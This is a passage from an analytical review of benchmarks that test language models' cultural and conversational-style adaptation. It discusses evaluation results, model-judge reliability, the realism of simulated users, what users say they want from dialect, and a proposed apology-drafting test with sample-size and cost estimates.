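| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.45 | 3.72 | 4.05 | 3.74 | 81.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
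| Mistral Small | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 68.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 4.02 | 3.73 | 81.2% |

The models differ most in honesty, which here includes factual accuracy and not overstating what one knows. Scenarios with a built-in cultural clash or taboo lowered the average score by only 0.04 to 0.08 points. Either the clashes and taboos were mild or a five-point scale is too coarse to show their effect.

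The judge also rated each conversation's plausibility, and the ratings ranged from 2.81 to 3.78 across assistants, even though every assistant faced the same simulated user and planned stages. Tan and colleagues think that weak assistants distort a conversation by losing track of the user's situation. If they are right, the difference in ratings is direct evidence that an assistant's replies affect the rest of the conversation, but the judge may simply have given lower ratings to conversations that contained strange replies.

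The assistant's own conversational style has no separate score, though harmlessness includes cultural sensitivity and some scenarios concern which title to use for someone. Tan and colleagues wanted practical tasks, so their instructions for writing scenarios rule out "How to respectfully talk to someone" as a subject. When the woman in Singapore writes "one line pls?", she gives a clear cue to style. An assistant that kept sending her long lists might get a lower helpfulness score, but the score would not show that style was the reason.

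### One model as user, judge and winner

GPT-5 mini ranked first, and two other OpenAI models ranked second and third. GPT-5 mini also wrote the detailed scenarios, simulated the users and judged the replies. A judge may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own, and a simulated user may respond best to an assistant whose writing resembles its own.

Tan and colleagues knew of this risk and had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 conversations. GPT-5 mini's scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time. The researchers also compared GPT-5 mini with ten other judges and with all 165 possible panels of three, and no other single judge agreed more closely with the human raters.

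This check does not rule out favouritism. The 1,250 conversations came from the training set, in which GPT-5 mini also played the assistant and could see the hidden criteria. The check therefore shows only that GPT-5 mini's ratings of its own guided replies are similar to people's. Testing whether it rates Claude or Mistral as fairly would require human ratings of those models' replies.

### From dialogue practice to quiz scores

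CultureConverse also tests whether quizzes and conversations draw on a shared ability. Tan and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and SEA-LION v4 8B, on 27,860 conversations with perfect scores. SEA-LION specialises in Southeast Asian languages. They then tested both models on new conversations and on seven cultural multiple-choice quizzes, a format that was not in the training data.

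| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | SEA-LION, before | SEA-LION, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in English (1–5) | 3.03 | 3.10 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| Conversations in regional languages (1–5) | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| Cultural quizzes | 56.12% | 57.00% | 48.78% | 49.30% |

Quiz accuracy rose by 0.88 percentage points for Llama and 0.52 for SEA-LION after the training. The training barely improved the conversations either. Llama's conversation score in English rose by 0.07, less than 2% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Because conversational skill changed so little, these results cannot show how closely it is related to quiz knowledge.

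The small rise also does not show that the two share a skill. The training conversations came from an assistant that could see the relevant taboos, so the models may have picked up a few facts and used them in the quizzes. Llama's English replies became more helpful (by 0.36 points) but slightly less honest and less harmless, which looks more like general practice at assisting people than cultural learning. Training on the same number of ordinary conversations would show how much of the gain was related to culture. Tan and colleagues call the gains modest and a "proof of feasibility".

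The experiment also tests whether a model that improves at conversation will then do better on quizzes, while a developer who relies on quizzes needs to know the reverse. Whether quiz accuracy rises or falls seems to depend on the training data, since in CulShield, training only on replies to trap questions lowered it.

### Simulated users are too polite

CCBench and CultureConverse both depend on models that imitate people, and two studies have compared these imitations with real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative than the real ones and more alike in style. They also tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without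 complaint where people would have objected.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled real people. GPT-5 mini, the simulated user in CultureConverse, scored 71.5 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. On communication style, which includes politeness and wordiness, GPT-5 mini scored 39.4 and the groups of people scored 87.4. For a single feature, the score is twice the smaller of the simulated and real frequencies, divided by their sum. A simulated user that was polite four times as often as real people, or a quarter as often, would score 40 (2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4).

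Simulated users also match some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks, and found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. They also measured the gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people, averaged across tasks of different difficulty. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English, and 18.9 points both for Indian participants and for Black speakers of African American English. The simulated users had no assigned nationality, so the result suggests that a simulated user behaves most like a white American by default. It does not show how well a model imitates an Indian user when told to.

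*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when researchers evaluate assistants over several turns. The findings are compatible, because a simulated user that doesn't write like a person can still show which assistant solves more problems. Tan and colleagues also countered some known faults of simulated users by having them reveal information in stages and giving them extra instructions on style.

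In tests of style adaptation, though, the model has to infer how to adapt from the user's manner. If simulated users from Brunei and Japan are all equally polite and patient, the assistant has little to adapt to. If their differences come from a model's assumptions about how people in Brunei and Japan write, an assistant with the same assumptions will do well whether or not they are accurate. Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the simulated user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than many that such tests report between models.

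## What an adequate test of style adaptation would need

A test of style adaptation needs a standard for a good reply, and that standard depends on what users want. A user from Japan or Nigeria might want an assistant to adopt the conversational style of the people around them, to understand that style while keeping its own, or to ignore local style unless asked. Most tests have made this choice for the user. Culturally-Aware Conversations, for example, gave points only for matching the style of the named country.

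### What users say they want

Most of the direct evidence is about dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how AI tools should choose between African American English and mainstream US English in seven situations. The options included always using one variety, detecting the user's variety automatically, and letting the user switch. Most participants wanted either mainstream English or a switch they controlled. They tended to prefer mainstream English for completing e-mails, but were more open to automatic detection for completing text messages. Both tools would finish the user's own sentences, so the difference seems to come from the formality of the setting.

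Zhou and colleagues base their distinction between understanding a user's dialect and writing in it on a survey of German dialect speakers. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among linguists and other native speakers of several national varieties of English. These annotators judged how common various grammatical features were and whether a model should use them in its replies. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard linguistic database. All of them recognised the filler "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", as common, but said a model should not use it.

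The team used these judgements to write dialogues, which annotators found more natural than dialogues from earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons. One earlier method had an Irish user say "thou". The result shows that people dislike exaggerated dialect, but both options were in dialect, so the comparison did not test whether people prefer dialect to standard English.

People's preferences about a chatbot's dialect are only a rough guide to their preferences about its manner. A Texan might find it absurd for a chatbot to say "y'all" and still want it to criticise gently. But in both dialect and manner, understanding a style is different from adopting it. If a user says that a suggestion "might be a little difficult", the assistant may need to recognise this as a refusal, even if it would not refuse that way itself.

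Some human styles are also unsuitable for a machine. Zhou and colleagues describe an AI-generated podcast script in which the hosts build rapport by talking about the old films a grandmother might watch. People do this by drawing on their own experience, which the model does not have. Self-disclosure has the same problem, since an assistant that described its own divorce to comfort a user would be making it up.

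### The case for adapting

An assistant that never adapts still has a conversational style, and users who find that style cold or pushy have to tolerate it or find ways around it. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English said they changed how they spoke so that language technology would understand them, which left them frustrated and alienated. A policy of staying neutral leaves the adapting to the users whose own style differs most from the assistant's default.

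The case for adapting style is strongest when a model writes to someone else on a user's behalf, because the user bears the consequences if the style is wrong. Even a user who wants plain speech from the assistant may want a deferential message to a boss.

Models can also adapt without causing offence, at least on average. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of interviews and social media posts, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. When given examples to imitate, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral generally produced African American English that the annotators judged to be as authentic as the human texts.

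### The case for restraint

The averages hide some bad failures. On a scale from −2 to 2, annotators gave Llama 3's continuations of social media posts an average of 0.14 for sounding like mockery, and the original posts −0.79. GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.18 for features of African American English, while the real speech scored 0.18. Neither result means that every reply was offensive, but a caricature can still offend the user who receives it, whatever the average score.

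Training for surface features can make this worse. *DiaLLM* (2026) compares ways of training models to write in varieties of English, and finds that the method with the best training score did not necessarily produce the most recognisable dialect. A test of Japanese manners that counted honorifics and apologies could similarly reward overusing them. Models may also produce more stereotypes when users write in non-standard varieties, according to research cited in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026).

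A subtler risk is that a model gives a user's wishes more or less weight depending on the user's country. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between following a local norm and allowing a personal preference that conflicts with it. At an Indian dinner, for instance, the norm is to wait for the host, but a guest wants to start while the food is hot. The models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed norms more often in East, Southeast and South Asian ones.

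This pattern may be reasonable, since norms are stricter in some countries than in others, and the people in the study's five-country survey also based their choices mainly on the country. Mistral 7B's behaviour is harder to defend, because it nearly always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Borah and colleagues call this error over-culturalising. The opposite error, over-personalising, is to treat a user's preference as sufficient and overlook what others expect.

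The evidence supports different targets for different kinds of writing. When a model drafts a message for the user to send to someone else, it should use the manner the reader is likely to expect, unless the user knows that the reader expects something else. When it replies to the user in its own voice, it should understand the user's manner but change its own only if the user shows that they want this, and a name or phone number is not enough to show it. Miao and colleagues give similar reasons for caution, including the risk of ignoring the nuances of people with two cultures. A test therefore has to penalise both too little adaptation and too much.

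### Naming the application and its audience

Even with these targets, nobody can say how formal "a reply for Japan" should be. Zhou and colleagues suggest aiming for localisation instead of general cultural competence. Software companies localise a product when they prepare it for a particular market, for instance by translating its menus. To do this, they need to know what the product does and who will use it, but they don't need a theory of the whole culture.

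For a language model, localisation means naming an application and an audience, then specifying how the model should behave there. A recipe app could suggest local substitutes for ingredients. A healthcare chatbot might do better to avoid assumptions about its users, since a wrong guess could stigmatise them. Its builders might also find it more useful to group users by medical literacy than by nationality. Zhou and colleagues compare this with websites that offer "Spanish" without letting users choose a regional variety. The websites' choice leaves some people out, but those people can at least see it and object.

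ChatGPT and its competitors have no single application or audience, which makes an adequate test difficult to design. A test can still sample several common uses, such as drafting e-mails and giving feedback, and report a separate score for each. These scores would replace the single score for "cultural competence", which was never very informative.

Localisation also leaves open who writes the specification. If a developer in California decides what Japanese office workers expect, the test itself may be built on a stereotype. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a better procedure. They recruited over 150 people from each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, checking for long-term ties to the culture and covering different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Participants then chose which situations to answer, but could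 use only those they rated at least 4 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and realism.

A test of style could use Yao and colleagues' procedure but would need different questions. They were studying values, so they removed questions in which the main action was settled and only how to express it was left open. A test of style would keep those questions and remove the others.

### What the agreement figures mean

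A test also needs a way to judge whether each reply meets its specification. Most of the newer tests use a model judge and report how often it agreed with people. The table shows these figures beside the agreement expected between two sets of random, evenly spread ratings. CulShield reports Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Test | What the judge decides | Reported agreement | Random ratings |
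|---|---|---|---|
| TaarofBench | Whether a reply meets a written expectation | 94% of 50 replies | 50% |
| CulShield | Whether a reply is harmful | κ = 0.85 | κ = 0 |
| CultureConverse | Scores from 1 to 5 | 90.1% within one point | 52% |
| CCBench | Whether a reply suits the user's preference | 64% and 62% of 50 replies | 50% |
| Igbo study | Cultural accuracy, from 0 to 2 | 87.5% within one point | 78% |
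| Igbo study | Fit to the situation, from 0 to 2 | 98.1% within one point | 78% |

The formula for kappa makes the yes-or-no tests easier to compare:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In TaarofBench, models passed roughly half of the scenarios, so chance agreement is about 50% and the judge's 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88. In CulShield, about 77% of replies broke a taboo, so if the replies that people checked had the same mix, the judge's kappa of 0.85 corresponds to about 95% raw agreement. The two judges were therefore about equally reliable at their tasks.

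But those tasks were fairly easy. The TaarofBench judge saw the expected behaviour and, as Sadr and colleagues point out, did not have to work out the norm. Its 94% agreement supports using it to compare replies with the written expectations, but does not show that those expectations are right, and even native speakers did not always meet them. Because the check covered only 50 replies, the true agreement could be anywhere from 84% to 98%. CulShield's kappa supports a coarse harm label, which can miss replies that are harmless but too blunt.

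CCBench's judge had a harder task, because whether advice suits someone's preference is often debatable. Varadarajan and colleagues found that two people agreed only 74% of the time. The judge's agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how many replies people considered suitable. This is too low to trust the judge on a single reply. Averages over thousands of replies are more reliable, but only if the judge's mistakes do not favour one model or one group of users.

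Tan and colleagues report that the CultureConverse judge was within one point of the human consensus more often (90.1%) than two people were within one point of each other (87.5%). A consensus of three raters contains less random error than one rater's score, so these figures don't show that the judge is better than a person. Two people's scores differed by 0.727 points on average. If the consensus is an average, a fourth person with the same amount of error would differ from it by about 0.727 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.59 points. The judge differed by 0.581, so it did about as well as one more human rater. Tan and colleagues consider the judge adequate for comparing overall scores, but not for replacing experts on questions of cultural truth.

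The Igbo study shows how misleading agreement "within one point" can be. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native-speaking linguist scored how well replies fitted the situation on a scale from 0 to 2. They gave exactly the same score 22.1% of the time, and Gemini's average score was 1.56, while the linguist's was 0.77. On this scale, only a 0 against a 2 counts as a disagreement, so the two were still within one point of each other 98.1% of the time. The corresponding figure for CultureConverse was 90.1%.

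The judge still ranked the replies well, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Some of the ranking was easy, because many of the smaller models' Igbo answers were endless repetitions that clearly belonged last.

Uzor and colleagues report that Gemini, acting as the judge, gave the same score as the linguist in 90.9% of cases for linguistic quality but only 59.8% for cultural accuracy. Gemini's average score for cultural accuracy was 0.574, while the linguist's was 0.054, which means that the linguist gave at least 94% of the replies a zero. A program that gave every reply a zero would therefore have matched the linguist far more often than Gemini did. Even with a single human rater, this is a strong reason not to assume that a judge that recognises fluent Igbo can also recognise correct Igbo customs.

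None of these checks measured whether a judge can tell a suitable style from an unsuitable one when the content is the same. A new test would have to include that check, using replies from every model it compares.

### One apology in five versions

The apology to an older Japanese colleague can serve as a worked example. Suppose the application is a tool for drafting e-mails, and its audience is staff at companies in Japan that use English as their working language. English makes it possible to write a version without cues, since a request in Japanese would already give the country away. People from the intended audience would choose the situations, and each situation would have these versions:

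| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Knowledge question | "How would a junior employee at a Japanese company usually apologise to an older colleague for a mistake?" |
| No cue | "I didn't check yesterday's figures, and the mistake affected an older colleague. I've corrected the file. Please write a short apology." |
| Implicit cues | The same request, but the colleague is "Sato-san" and works in "our Osaka office" |
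| Background stated | The no-cue request plus "We're both Japanese and work in Japan." |
| Norm rejected | The previous request plus "We've shared an office for ten years, and formal e-mails make him laugh." |

The knowledge question has no answer options because models in the Igbo study often picked the right option without being able to explain it. The test could also include a multiple-choice version to show how much that format raises the score.

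The last version contains no instruction to write informally, so the model has to realise for itself that the norm does not suit this user and this colleague. With such an instruction, the test would measure only whether the model can follow it.

All the drafts should contain the same apology, admission and correction. One group of checkers, or a model judge that has passed a test on this task, marks any draft that drops one of these or invents a fact. Those failures go into a separate score, so that tact can't make up for a false confession and a blunt draft isn't penalised for missing facts.

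Local raters then see each draft with a line about the two colleagues, but do not know which model or version produced it. They mark it as too casual or blunt, suitable, or too formal or deferential. They should not pick a favorite draft because, as Yao and colleagues argue, preferences mix agreement about values with qualities such as fluency and helpfulness. A draft passes if at least three of five raters call it suitable. This threshold serves as an accepted range for free text, and the other two labels show which way a draft misses it.

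Using five raters is a compromise. If 70% of the audience would accept a draft, it passes a majority vote 78% of the time with three raters, 84% with five and 90% with nine. Some disagreement reflects real differences of opinion rather than careless rating. Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least when judging situations in their own country. The models they tested could match the majority's choice but not the spread of opinion, for which the highest correlation was 0.24. The published results should therefore include the individual ratings as well as the pass rate.

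Each comparison then answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Knowledge question and background stated | Whether the model applies a norm it knows |
| No cue and background stated | Whether the country improves on the default style |
| Implicit cues and background stated | Whether the model can work out the country for itself |
| Background stated and norm rejected | Whether a person can override the national norm |
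| Japanese cues and another country's cues | Whether the change is specific to Japan |

The first comparison includes only situations in which the model answered the knowledge question correctly. The last comparison guards against a result like the one in CAPRI, where a cue to almost any country made a model switch from "evening" to "night".

Two simple baselines would make the scores easier to interpret. One is drafts by office workers from the intended audience, mixed in with the models' drafts, to show what a good human score is. The other is a program that always writes "Please accept my sincere apology" followed by the facts. It would probably do well when the background is stated and badly when the user rejects the norm. A model with the same pattern of scores may have learned only to be formal with everyone.

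### How many items

Suppose a model's drafts pass 60% of the time when the user states a background and 50% of the time when the model has to infer it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of items needed in each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The fraction compares the random variation in the two pass rates with the difference between them. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 items per version is a reasonable target. Culturally-Aware Conversations has 48 items per country, and a test with that many could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

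The 390 situations must all be different, including other apologies, requests and refusals, because repeating one apology would show only how the model handles that apology. The formula is for separate samples, but using the same situations in both versions reduces the number needed because each situation serves as its own control. About 235 are enough if only 30% of situations change between pass and fail from one version to the other. More are needed if the situations closely resemble one another. Checking whether two models' gaps differ by 10 points takes about twice as many items as measuring one gap.

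An unreliable judge raises the number of items needed much faster. If a judge is right 94% of the time and errs equally in both directions, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.8, and the test needs about 500 items. If it is right 64% of the time, the difference shrinks to 2.8 points and the test needs about 5,000. Adding items does not correct for a judge that systematically favours one model's style.

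### What it would cost and miss

With 390 situations, four draft versions and five raters per draft, testing one model in one country would take 7,800 ratings. Raters for Culturally-Aware Conversations took a little under a minute per item. At a minute each, the ratings would take 130 hours and cost 1,950 dollars at 15 dollars an hour, the rate Miao and colleagues paid their annotators. Testing ten models in eight countries would cost 156,000 dollars, not including pay for writing the situations, checking the facts and drafting the human baseline. The ratings can't be reused for later models because each model writes its own drafts.

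It would cost less to have local raters score a sample of each model's responses and an automated judge score the rest, as long as the judge agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with one another.

Even the full version would leave a lot unmeasured. It covers one message at a time, so it can't measure whether a model corrects itself after a user says a draft sounds stiff. It scores drafts of messages to a colleague, not how the assistant itself talks to the user, which would need a separate specification based on what users want. It leaves out the ways the Japanese language shows respect. Its raters only imagine being the colleague, and an actual colleague might react differently to a real apology from someone they know.

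Live experiments can fill some of these gaps. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), American and Latin American participants each talked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 rounds. They reacted to its replies during the conversation and could afterwards tag replies as disrespectful or culturally unknowledgeable. They also completed surveys before and after. The conversations increased empathy among the Americans but not among the Latin Americans. A panel rating the chatbot's messages could easily have missed this difference.
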